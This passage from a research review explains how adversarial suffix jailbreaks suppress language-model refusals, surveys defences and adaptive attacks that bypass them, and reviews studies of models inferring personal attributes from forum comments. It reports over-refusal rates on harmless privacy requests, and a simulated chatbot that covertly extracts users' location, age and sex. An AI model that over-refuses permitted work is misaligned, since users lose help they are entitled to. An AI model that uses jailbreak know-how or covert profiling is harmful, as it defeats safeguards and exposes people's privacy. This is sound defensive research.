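Their evidence about suffixes is much more limited, because it comes from one suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with random strings of the same length, then measured how closely the activations at the last token pointed along the refusal direction. The match was strong for the plain requests and stayed strong with random strings, but with the adversarial suffix it fell to about the level of harmless requests. The drop therefore isn't just an effect of adding random text. But the researchers didn't restore the direction to see whether the refusals came back, so the test shows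 that the direction weakens when the suffix works without establishing that the weakening is the cause.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found the same association across six kinds of jailbreak, including suffixes. All six weakened the refusal direction in most cases, by as much as 83%. The researchers also confirmed in four models that removing the direction was enough to disable refusal. Together, these results make it likely that suffixes work at least partly by weakening the direction, although the jailbreak measurements are only correlational.

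### Taking attention away from the request

Arditi and colleagues also examined the eight attention heads (parallel units that each do part of the attention step) that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally drew on the words of the request, but when the study's one suffix was present, they drew mostly on the suffix.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* tested this idea with far more suffixes, mainly on a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, the researchers blocked attention between the suffix and one later part of the text at a time. The jailbreak almost always failed when they blocked the path from the suffix to the final template tokens, but only occasionally when they blocked other paths.

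This could have been because the suffix can't produce an agreeable opening without that path. To check, the researchers wrote an agreeable opening into the reply and blocked the path again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the jailbreaks still failed. So the suffix must do more than supply the first words, and the shallow-alignment account alone doesn't explain this additional effect.

In the reverse experiment, the researchers used 300 pairs of attacks, each with one success and one failure on the same request. They copied the output of the attention step at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, even though the text of the prompt hadn't changed. Copying a few tokens of the reply as well helped only slightly. Blocking and copying are both interventions, so they give strong evidence that this path matters, at least in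 the models tested.

The researchers then measured how much of the information reaching the last template token came from the suffix. If *Y* is the total output of attention at that token and *Y*ₛ is the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's share is

*D*ₛ = (*Y*ₛ · *Y*) / (*Y* · *Y*),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. In a made-up example, the suffix contributes (9, 3) and the request contributes (1, −3), for a total of (10, 0). The suffix's share is 90/100, or 90%, and the request's is 10%.

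On 30 harmful requests, suffixes found by search had more than 1.5 times the influence of other added text, including random characters, instructions about style and a hand-written jailbreak. In some layers, nearly all the influence came from the suffix rather than the request. A hand-written jailbreak can evidently work without taking over attention to the same degree, so this explanation may apply only to suffixes found by search.

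Suffixes with more influence also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation in the most informative layer was 0.55, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. This moderate correlation leaves most of the differences between suffixes unexplained. The trend also appeared when the researchers looked only at attempts that ended in refusal, so it isn't just a side effect of success. They saw a similar relation in a small Qwen2.5 model. Reducing the strongest of these contributions also weakened the attack in Gemma, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, which is the basis of a proposed defence.

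### Why the accounts fit together

The three accounts seem to describe mostly the same process. Attention normally carries information about a harmful request to the template tokens, where the activations point along the refusal direction and make a refusal the likely opening. The rest of the reply usually follows from the opening. A suffix interferes early in this process by taking up attention that would have gone to the request, which weakens the activation along the refusal direction and makes an agreeable opening more likely.

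Some direct evidence links attention to the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues found that the eight heads they examined shifted attention towards the suffix and contributed less to that direction, but they tested only one suffix. The best experiments on attention used a different model, and the researchers left the relation to such directions for later work. The sequence is a reasonable inference from several studies, each of which tested part of it.

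The accounts differ on what should happen after an agreeable opening. In the Gemma 2 experiment, blocking the suffix after that point still mattered a good deal. It would hardly have mattered if shallow alignment were the whole explanation, because the suffix would have been needed only to produce the opening.

Studies also appear to conflict over whether a suffix stops a model from recognising harm. Arditi and colleagues found that suffixes strongly suppressed the refusal direction, but they cite an earlier study in which suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings can be right if the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, summarises 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found this separation. They located a signal of harmfulness at the request and a signal of refusal at the template tokens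 that follow it, and changed the two independently. Under some jailbreaks, the model still represented the request as harmful but no longer refused it.

### Refusals have several components

According to *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that many different directions in the same model can control refusal, so the "one direction" account now looks too simple.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether the way models refuse depends on the reason for refusing. They calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some kinds concerned harm, such as hate speech or help with crimes. Others concerned requests that the model couldn't fulfil, or that were too vague or incomplete to answer. In Gemma, most pairs of directions had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and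 several were close to 0, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

Yet adding almost any of these directions made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, until it refused nearly everything. The kind of refusal depended on the direction. One produced moral objections, another produced remarks about not being human, and another produced short expressions of confusion.

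Removing directions showed more of a difference. After the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were vague, incomplete or beyond their abilities. Removing a direction calculated from all 11 kinds of refusal together reversed 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma, while directions based on a single kind usually reversed far fewer. The researchers also broke the activations down into smaller features and found a core group that many kinds of refusal share, along with others specific to a topic or style.

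This could matter for attribute inference, where a model asked to guess a stranger's city might refuse because the question invades someone's privacy or because the text seems to contain too little information. A suffix that weakens safety refusals might leave refusals for lack of information in place. Joad and colleagues had no category specifically for private information, so this is only a possibility.

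Having several components doesn't necessarily make refusal more robust. Coalson and Hong point out that removing one direction still disabled refusals of harmful requests in their four models, so the remaining components did not compensate for its loss.

### Reasoning models

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, so a refusal no longer has to depend on the first few tokens after the user's message. The model can move towards or away from refusing over several paragraphs of reasoning.

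In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open-weight reasoning models. They gave each one 1,946 requests and generated five chains of reasoning per request and five replies from each chain. Replies that shared a chain agreed much more often than replies that shared only the request. The reasoning therefore affected the outcome and was not merely a restatement of a decision the model had already made.

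They then examined requests where different chains of thought led to different outcomes. In a DeepSeek model based on Llama, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model refused. One opening sentence could lead to refusal every time, while another with almost the same meaning led to compliance nearly every time. This resembles shallow alignment, except that the outcome depends on the start of the reasoning rather than the start of the reply. However, the DeepSeek model had learned to reason by imitating a larger model. In GPT-OSS-20B, which was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules, the outcome developed more gradually. The type of training may not be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS-20B is also the larger of the two models.

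The refusal direction exists in these models too. Removing it made all four answer harmful requests more often, but the effect was less reliable than in models that don't reason first. It also did more damage, typically lowering scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the direction has less control. The researchers used the same DeepSeek model and 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They shifted its activations away from refusal and varied what happened to the reasoning.

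| Activations | Reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted | Original kept | 39% |
| Shifted | Removed | 70% |
| Shifted | Written again during the shift | 94% |
| Unchanged | Copied from a shifted run | 48% |

The original reasoning partly protected the refusal, since removing it raised the answer rate from 39% to 70%. New reasoning written under the shift weakened the refusal, and some of this effect remained when that reasoning was used in a run with normal activations. In this model, the refusal depends on both the activations and the written reasoning. The result covers only one small model, and the researchers did not establish which parts of the reasoning caused these effects.

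Researchers have tested the refusal direction on reasoning models and found something like shallow alignment in one of them. The attention takeover experiments described above used three small models without a reasoning stage. Yamaguchi et al. and Yang et al. changed the activations or the reasoning directly, so their results don't show how an adversarial suffix would affect either.

### Whether refused answers remain in the model

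If a suffix only removes a refusal, the model must already have been able to produce the answer. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested whether such answers can be read from a model's activations without a jailbreak. They asked two Gemma 2 models and Yi 6B for numbers that the models often refused to give, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation or the share of them with a criminal record. The models refused 63% of the questions overall. The researchers then used hand-written jailbreaks, not adversarial suffixes, to get answers.

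Next, they gave each model a harmless sentence that mentioned the occupation but not the question, and recorded the activations. They fitted a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, to predict the number the model had given when jailbroken. For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between prediction and answer was around 0.7 for most questions about occupations, and above 0.9 for some. The correlations were lower for the two smaller models. For questions about the average IQ of countries, the correlation exceeded 0.8 in all three models.

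Probes fitted to the base models sometimes also worked on the chat versions, which suggests that later training left some of these associations in place and taught the models not to state them. The probes' predictions also matched how the models ranked some occupations when the researchers asked them to compare two at a time, but this is also a correlation and doesn't prove that the models used the same information for both tasks.

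These results do not show that the numbers are true, because Shrivastava and Holtzman checked the probes against the models' own answers, and many of the questions have no reliable answer. A probe that predicts a model's answer about how intelligent people in an occupation are may be predicting a stereotype.

The study also does not show that models can infer facts about private individuals. It covered countries, occupations, political leaders and invented people, and the probes worked less well on the last two. The harmless sentence contained no clues, so any information had to come from associations learned in training. Deducing a stranger's city from a comment about a hook turn is a different task because the text contains the clue. A stereotype about an occupation could still influence a model's guess at the income of someone who mentions their job.

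The questions about invented people show most clearly why an answer after a jailbreak may be worthless. When asked for a fictional person's age, the three models refused between 84% and 100% of the time. With one of the jailbreaks, they gave a number in every case, even though these people had no age.

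## Tests of defences against suffixes

A provider can defend against suffixes by rejecting prompts that contain strange text, altering the prompt to damage the suffix, training the model to keep refusing when a suffix disturbs its activations, or running separate programs that check the prompt and the reply. Most of these defences block a large share of suffixes in their developers' own tests, but they often do much worse against attackers who know about the defence. Some of the apparent gains also come from models that have started refusing harmless requests.

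### Filters for improbable text

Suffixes from the 2023 search look like gibberish, so a provider can try to catch them by checking for gibberish. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probabilities to the tokens of a text. For a text with tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ,

PPL = exp[−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁…*t*ᵢ₋₁)].

A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold. If every token in a prompt has a probability of 1 in 20, the prompt's perplexity is 20. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, cites an early study in which nearly 90% of suffixes had a perplexity above 1,000.

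Measuring perplexity over the whole prompt can miss a suffix because the request is included in the average. Suppose a 40-token request has a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 5,000. Their combined perplexity is about 126, which may be below the threshold. A windowed filter measures short stretches of the prompt separately, so it would find the stretch at 5,000.

The windowed version also works better against attackers who know about it. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), the researchers changed the search to also favour low perplexity. The resulting attacks almost always passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one.

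Neither version is much use against readable jailbreaks. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) reports that a perplexity filter did very well against suffixes but failed completely against readable jailbreaks written by another language model. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same pattern for prompt injections. Automated searches also don't always produce gibberish. In one small test in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), an attack raised the average perplexity of only 9 of the 21 texts. Perplexity also varied so much between texts that any threshold would have misclassified many of them, and the paper concludes that the filter is not practical on its own.

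Perplexity filters, which flag improbable text, can reject harmless prompts. Google's researchers warn that code, web links and mathematics are naturally improbable. According to the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), Alon and Kamfonas found in 2023 that perplexity alone could wrongly flag a large share of prompts. A second classifier that also considers the prompt's length can correct some of these errors.

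### Random changes and shortened prompts

A suffix found by automated search depends on its exact tokens, but a person or a model can usually still understand a request with a few typos. SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence, uses this difference. It copies the prompt several times, randomly changes some characters in each copy, and gets a reply to each. A classifier then marks each reply as jailbroken or not, and the majority decides the outcome.

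The vote helps only if the random changes usually break the attack. If they break a suffix in 80% of copies, the attack succeeds 20% of the time with one copy and about 1% of the time with a majority vote over 11 copies, provided the copies fail independently. But if the changes break a sturdier attack in only 40% of copies, the same vote raises its success rate from 60% to about 75%.

*Against The Achilles' Heel* reports that SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of suffixes to below 1%. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* tested it against readable jailbreaks that another model had revised with the defence in place, and these succeeded between 8% and 60% of the time, depending on the target model. SmoothLLM also takes more compute, because the model has to generate a reply to each of ten copies of the prompt.

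Another defence, erase-and-check, shortens the prompt instead of scrambling it. It removes tokens from the end, up to some maximum number, and runs a filter for harmful requests on each shortened version. If the filter flags any version, the system rejects the prompt. If the suffix is no longer than the maximum, one of the versions is the original request without it. The system is therefore guaranteed to catch the request with a suffix at least as reliably as the filter catches it without one, and few defences come with a guarantee of this kind.

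Erase-and-check can wrongly reject harmless prompts because each one has to pass the filter many times. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of texts and checks 21 versions of each prompt, it could reject up to 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure would be lower, because versions of the same prompt tend to get the same verdict. In the 2026 comparison, erase-and-check gave the best protection against suffixes and two other kinds of attack, but it made the model significantly less helpful.

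### Training the model to resist

Coalson and Hong compared five defences, including one of their own, that retrain the model, unlike those described so far. They reran the suffix search on each retrained model, so each was tested against suffixes made specifically for it.

The simplest of the five, recovery training, uses replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, as Qi and colleagues had done.

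Two of the methods are forms of adversarial training, in which a program attacks the model during training and the model learns to refuse anyway. Running a full suffix search at every step would take far too long. Continuous adversarial training instead changes the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. The changed lists need not match any real token, so the program can use a mixture of "lamp" and "river", for example, that nobody could type. Latent adversarial training makes similar changes to the activations deeper inside the model.

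The last two methods work on the refusal direction, the pattern in the activations that suffixes tend to weaken. DeepRefusal removes this direction at random layers and tokens while training the model to refuse anyway. Coalson and Hong call their method fail-closed alignment, after the engineering term for a system that denies access when part of it breaks. It finds a direction that controls refusal, removes it, and trains the model until it refuses without that direction. It then finds the new direction the model relies on, removes both, and trains again, continuing in this way for ten rounds. If the first two directions lie along the first two numbers of an activation (6, 3, 2), the second round works with (0, 0, 2), and the model has to learn to refuse using what remains.

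The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B. The harmless requests in the third column come from XSTest, a collection of safe requests that look dangerous. Those in the fourth are ordinary instructions. The last column is a score out of ten for conversations over several turns.

| Training | Suffix attacks that succeeded | Dangerous-looking harmless requests answered | Ordinary requests answered | Conversation score |
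|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 58.0% | 72% | 99.3% | 6.0 |
| Recovery training | 3.5% | 30% | 96.6% | 5.0 |
| Continuous adversarial | 19.5% | 20% | 95.9% | 5.2 |
| Latent adversarial | 1.0% | 10% | 86.8% | 4.7 |
| DeepRefusal | 5.5% | 60% | 95.8% | 5.2 |
| Fail-closed | 1.5% | 46% | 97.4% | 5.5 |

Latent adversarial training has the lowest attack success rate, but it made the model refuse nine out of ten harmless requests that looked dangerous and about one in eight ordinary ones. A model that refused everything would score 0% in the second column. Fail-closed training gave about the same protection and left the model much more helpful. The test used 200 harmful requests, so the difference between 1.0% and 1.5% is a single request.

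The third column may be a little less reliable because it rests on only 50 requests from XSTest, and Coalson and Hong trained their model on the other 200, which are very similar. The ordinary requests and the conversation score don't have this problem, and fail-closed training did better than the other four methods on both.

The ranking of the other methods depends heavily on the model. Continuous adversarial training was the weakest against suffixes on Llama 2, yet it cut their success rate to 1.0% on both Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Recovery training worked well on Llama 2 but barely helped on Qwen2.5, where it lowered the rate from 46% to 43%. Fail-closed training kept the rate between 1% and 3% on all five models in the main test. After this training, Llama 3 still answered 92% of the harmless requests that look dangerous, down from 98%.

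The researchers also tested a newer model, Granite 4.1 8B. Suffixes succeeded 70% of the time on the model with no extra training, 10% after fail-closed training and 4% after DeepRefusal. But the DeepRefusal model answered only 38% of the harmless requests that looked dangerous, while the fail-closed model answered all of them.

An experiment on Llama 3 suggests that the method works for the intended reason. Removing all ten directions at once from the fail-closed model raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0% to only 1%. The researchers also trained a version in which each round removed only the latest direction, so the model could go back to relying on earlier ones. Removing all ten from that version raised its rate to 97%. Suffixes weakened the first five directions in the fail-closed model by only 10% to 15%. The other five were almost inactive on harmful requests, and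 the researchers don't know what the later rounds of training changed.

Results for suffixes may not hold for other jailbreaks. Across six kinds of attack and five models, the average attack success rate was 1.6% after fail-closed training, not significantly better than the 2.1% after latent adversarial training. One attack that disguises the wording of the request still worked 21.5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B. When the researchers wrote the start of a harmful answer into Llama 3's reply, the fail-closed model continued it in more than 80% of cases. An attacker who uses only a suffix can't do this directly, but some services and all open-weight models let users write the start of a reply.

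Each training step of the two adversarial methods needs about 11 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, while fail-closed training needs about twice as much.

Circuit breakers, another group of defences, are meant to stop harmful answers partway through. Training redirects the internal states that lead to harmful text towards nonsense. A suffix may still prevent the refusal, but the model should fail to produce anything useful.

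### Attackers who know about the defence

Nearly all the low numbers above measure only how well existing attacks work on a defended model. A provider usually has to choose a defence and leave it in place for a while, so attackers can study it, try again after each failure, and share anything that works. If a defence stops 99% of known suffixes, attackers will look for the kind it doesn't stop. Attacks adapted to a defence can work much better than existing ones. Almost every attack passed the plain perplexity filter once the search took perplexity into account.

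Researchers call a test adaptive when the attack is designed for the particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences, including circuit breakers. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero.

Coalson and Hong's test falls between the two. They searched for new suffixes on each defended model, which is a much stricter test than reusing old ones. But they used the standard search with its standard settings, and did not redesign it to deal with several refusal directions. It is safest to read their 1.5% as the success rate of an ordinary suffix search, and to expect a higher rate from a determined specialist.

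Stricter tests are rare, probably in part because they take a lot of computing time. Coalson and Hong estimate that their project used about 5,200 hours on graphics processors. About 80% of that time went on producing attacks and only 6% on training models.

A defence that fails an adaptive test can still be useful. Many people who try jailbreaks copy them, and a filter that blocks copied suffixes will stop most of these people. It gives much less protection against someone with the skill and time to search for a new suffix, and this weakness matters most when a single success could do serious harm.

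### Models that reason about policy

Some developers train a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. The model can identify what the user is requesting and which rule applies, and base its reply on that reasoning. A suffix therefore has to affect the reasoning, or make the model ignore it, as well as produce a first sentence that agrees to the request.

Suffixes rarely worked on GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained in this way, but Tan and colleagues had no version of the model without the reasoning to compare it with, so their result can't show how much the reasoning contributed. When Yang and colleagues disturbed a model's activations, its original reasoning partly protected its refusals, which gives some independent support to the idea that reasoning helps.

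It isn't clear whether the training methods above would also help reasoning models. Coalson and Hong left them out for lack of suitable benchmarks and attacks, and they point out that such models may refuse by a different mechanism.

### Classifiers and the newest models

A classifier in this setting is a separate program that estimates whether a prompt or reply belongs to a forbidden category. It makes attacks harder because a suffix that works on the chat model may have no effect on the classifier. A classifier that checks only the reply doesn't read the suffix. If a suffix makes the model comply 20% of the time and the classifier misses 5% of harmful replies, 1% of attempts succeed, provided the two kinds of failure are independent.

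The large providers now combine classifiers with trained refusals. OpenAI describes three layers for its GPT-6 Astra model, which are refusals by the model, classifiers, and later checks to detect and stop abuse. For the earlier GPT-5.6, it had added classifiers that read the model's activations rather than its text. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattack requests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers might still stop some of the requests that Astra did not refuse. OpenAI gives one figure for the whole set of jailbreaks, so we cannot tell how often Astra would refuse a request with an adversarial suffix.

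Such safeguards are hard to judge from a single assessment, as Anthropic's recent models show. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that breaking their cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". By 1 July, a jailbreak had led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic had added a classifier in response. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the new classifier blocked that technique in more than 99% of cases. This is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the known problem but, like any test on existing attacks, it provides little evidence about whether the safeguards would stop the next technique.

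In the September system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic said that it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. That statement is also about jailbreaks in general, so tests on open-weight models are more informative about suffixes. Their results range from 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B to 70% on Granite 4.1 8B. The researchers used different requests and judges, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too wide to assume that a recent model is resistant.

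### Requests that do not look harmful

A classifier learns from examples of the requests it should catch. The most heavily defended categories have little to do with privacy. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) names cybersecurity and biology as the areas where Fable has strong safeguards. A classifier for cyberattacks can look for signs such as malicious code or a plan to break into someone's network. Neither the comment about the hook turn nor a question about where its writer lives contains anything like that.

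That question would be difficult even for a classifier designed for privacy, because people with different purposes might type the same words. Someone could ask it about their own comment before posting, to see how much the comment reveals. A teacher could use it as a geography puzzle, and a stalker could use it to find a victim. Checking the reply doesn't help much either, since "Melbourne" is a harmless word and the answer to many harmless questions.

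Other defences have the same problem, though less obviously. SmoothLLM damages the suffix in several copies of the prompt, which gives the model another chance to refuse, but a model that would have answered the plain request will answer nearly every copy. The guarantee for erase-and-check covers only requests that the filter recognises as harmful once the suffix is removed. If the filter recognises 10% of attribute-inference requests as harmful, the guarantee covers only that 10%.

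A perplexity filter doesn't depend on the topic, so it should catch a gibberish suffix after a question about someone's home city as easily as after one about explosives. That would protect whatever refusals the model makes, but it does nothing about plain requests that the model already answers. The filter might also reject some innocent prompts that quote forum comments, which are often full of slang, spelling mistakes and links.

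The training methods are harder to assess as defences against the inference of personal attributes, because Coalson and Hong tested them on AdvBench and HarmBench, two general collections of harmful requests. A model that has learned to resist suffixes on those requests may not resist them when someone asks it to guess a stranger's age.

### Harmless requests refused

A provider could reduce attribute inference by making its model much more cautious about anything personal, but the model would then refuse many ordinary questions about privacy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) measured such mistaken refusals in *OR-Bench*. They used a language model to turn harmful requests into similar but harmless ones, and kept those that at least two of three other models classified as safe. One example is a request for help getting legal, authorised access to restricted data. The full set has 80,000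 requests in ten categories, including privacy.

The researchers also made a harder set of about 1,000 harmless requests, each refused by at least three of the largest or newest models. The table gives some of the models' refusal rates on this set. All the models are old now, so the figures are mainly useful as history.

| Model | Privacy requests refused | All requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
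| Claude 3 Opus | 90.2 | 91.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.7 | 43.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, first version | 63.1 | 57.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, last version | 22.2 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4o, first version | 10.6 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 4.0 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.6 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.5 | 3.0 |

These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would have seen, because the researchers chose requests that were likely to cause refusals. On the full set, which also consisted of borderline requests, Claude 2.1 refused 73% and the first GPT-3.5 Turbo 49%. Refusals of privacy questions ranged from 4.0% to 99.1% across models, and in several, including Llama 3 70B and the last GPT-3.5 Turbo, privacy was the category with the most wrongful refusals. Developers evidently had very different ideas about what a model should refuse, or had not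 decided very deliberately.

Models that refused more harmful requests usually refused more harmless ones as well (rank correlation 0.89). The last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused far fewer harmless requests than the first, but it refused only 62% of harmful ones. Adding an instruction to be safe as well as helpful made GPT-3.5 Turbo refuse about 35% more harmful requests and about 55% more harmless ones. With the same kind of instruction, Mistral Large refused about 20% more harmful requests and only about 10% more harmless ones. SmoothLLM changed both rates only slightly.

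The trade-off is therefore real, but it varies considerably, as it did in Coalson and Hong's experiments. Some recent evidence comes from Fable and Mythos, which are the same underlying model with and without Fable's strong safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post on version 5.1, paddo (2026) notes that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on a coding benchmark because cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks. These safeguards can pass a request to a different model instead of refusing it. According to paddo, every attack that succeeded in Anthropic's own tests happened on that fallback model.

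Anthropic has been trying to block fewer harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. In September, Anthropic said that Fable 5.1's classifiers made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's had at launch but would still block some harmless uses.

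Outside these specially protected areas, wrongful refusals seem to have become less of a problem. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model's rate of wrongful refusals is among the lowest of any recent model. But in coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 and also refused harmless ones more often.

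## Measurements of how well models infer personal attributes and how often they refuse

Defences against suffixes protect refusals, so they can limit attribute inference only if models already refuse such requests, which they rarely did in 2023. Staab and colleagues gave nine models real comments by 520 Reddit users and asked the models to infer eight personal attributes of the users. The models from two of the four providers never refused, and the best model's first guess was right 85.5% of the time.

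### The Reddit study

The researchers randomly picked 520 public profiles with 5,814 comments in total, dating from 2012 to early 2016. They used only comments from 381 forums that seemed likely to contain personal information, such as forums about particular cities.

The profiles had no ground-truth labels, so two of the researchers read them all and labelled whatever attributes they could infer about each author. They rated every label for certainty and difficulty, and could use a search engine for the hardest ones. They could also see which forum each comment came from, which the models couldn't. The researchers relied on the forum's name for 51 labels, and GPT-4 still got many of these right from the comments alone.

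The main test used the 1,066 labels that the readers were at least "quite certain" about. An exact age counted as right if it was within five years, and income only had to be placed in the correct one of five bands. The table shows how often GPT-4's first guess was right.

| Attribute | Labels scored | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8 |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7 |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5 |
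| Location | 232 | 86.2 |
| Age | 120 | 78.3 |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6 |
| Education | 115 | 67.8 |
| Income | 40 | 62.5 |

GPT-4 reached 95.2% accuracy when allowed three guesses per attribute. Larger models did better, and Llama 2's score rose from 51% for the smallest version to 66% for the largest.

GPT-4's low cost is probably more worrying than its accuracy. The two readers needed 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, or roughly four cents per profile. The comparison is a little unfair to the readers, because they also rated their own certainty and the program ran eight requests at once, but no reasonable correction would close a roughly 100-fold gap in cost.

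GPT-4 could still infer many personal attributes after a commercial anonymisation tool had removed places, names, ages and dates from the text. Its accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Across the attributes that the tool was supposed to hide, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the easiest labels, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest. The tool removes what people state outright, so it does less to hide attributes that must be inferred from indirect clues.

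Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that secretly tried to learn its users' place of residence, age and sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who were told not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59.2% of the time.

Meta's and OpenAI's models refused none of the requests about the Reddit profiles, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of the refusals by Google's models may have been reactions to sensitive topics. Even if every refusal had been about privacy, an adversarial suffix that removed them all would have gained at most 11 more replies per 100 requests to Google's models and none from OpenAI's GPT-4.

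The low refusal rates don't mean these models were permissive in general. Llama 2 70B refused nearly all of Cui and colleagues' harmless questions about privacy, yet the Llama 2 models never refused to infer a stranger's income or home city. Developers had evidently trained them to refuse requests that sound dangerous, and a request to play a guessing game with forum comments doesn't sound dangerous.

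### Base rates, labels and memory

The 85.5% accuracy covers only attributes that a human reader could work out. The researchers scored about a quarter of the 4,160 possible facts (eight attributes for each of 520 people). They were certain enough about income to score it for only 40 people, so the study doesn't show that GPT-4 could tell a typical Reddit user's income 62.5% of the time. It also gives no accuracy for the other three quarters of the facts, where a confident wrong guess could also do harm.

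Easy questions also raise the average. Sex had only two possible answers and relationship status only four, and together they made up 42% of the scored labels. Without them, GPT-4's accuracy drops to about 78%.

When there are few possible answers, it is easy to score well without reading anything. If 80% of the users were men, answering "male" every time would be right 80% of the time. A fairer measure is the share of such mistakes that the model avoids,

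(*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*),

where *a* is the model's accuracy and *b* is the score from always giving the commonest answer. For sex, with *a* at 97.8% and *b* at 80%, this comes to 89%. For relationship status, with *a* at 91.5% and *b* at 85%, it is only 43%. Both values of *b* are made up, but they show how similar accuracies can mean very different things.

There is better evidence for sex. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 tweets by 1,900 authors from a competition whose organisers had supplied the correct answers, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the tweets. The competition's data were balanced between men and women, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4 was right 90.2% of the time. The best specialised program in the original competition scored 82.2%, though on a different sample.

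The Reddit labels depend on a reader's judgment. A second reader checked about a quarter of the data and agreed with the first on 222 of the 246 labels that both were fairly certain about. GPT-4 was right on 92.7% of those 222, which suggests that some of its apparent errors were doubtful labels. But two readers and a model can all make the same mistake about the same text, so their agreement doesn't prove that a label is correct.

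The models might also have been trained on these comments and memorized facts about the people who wrote them. To check, the researchers gave models the beginnings of 720 longer comments and compared their continuations with the originals. The only matches were text that appears all over the internet, such as well-known jokes and web addresses. The researchers couldn't run this check on Anthropic's models. The check also detects only memorized wording, so it could miss a fact that a model had learned about a user without memorizing the exact words. Still, large-scale copying seems unlikely to explain the results.

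### Invented people and newer models

Staab and colleagues didn't publish the Reddit data, because it would have exposed real people. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with SynthPAI, a set of 7,823 comments by 300 invented people. Language models wrote the comments in character, and the researchers knew every character's attributes. The comments are convincing, at least when read individually. Forty people who tried to tell them from real Reddit comments were right 51.9% of the time.

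The researchers tested 18 models, and GPT-4 again scored highest, at 76%. They think the score was lower than on Reddit mainly because real people sometimes state their age or city outright, which SynthPAI's invented users were told not to do. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) adds that these invented users post less than real ones and write much shorter comments, which also gives a model less text to draw on.

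SynthPAI offers a rare check on labels that people guess, because its characters' true attributes are known. Yukhymenko and colleagues found that 83% of the human labels matched those attributes. If the Reddit labels were also 83% accurate, GPT-4, which agreed with 85.5% of them, could have a true accuracy anywhere from 68.5% to 97.5%, depending on how often it shared the labelers' mistakes. The real range is probably narrower, since the Reddit study left out labels that the labelers were unsure of.

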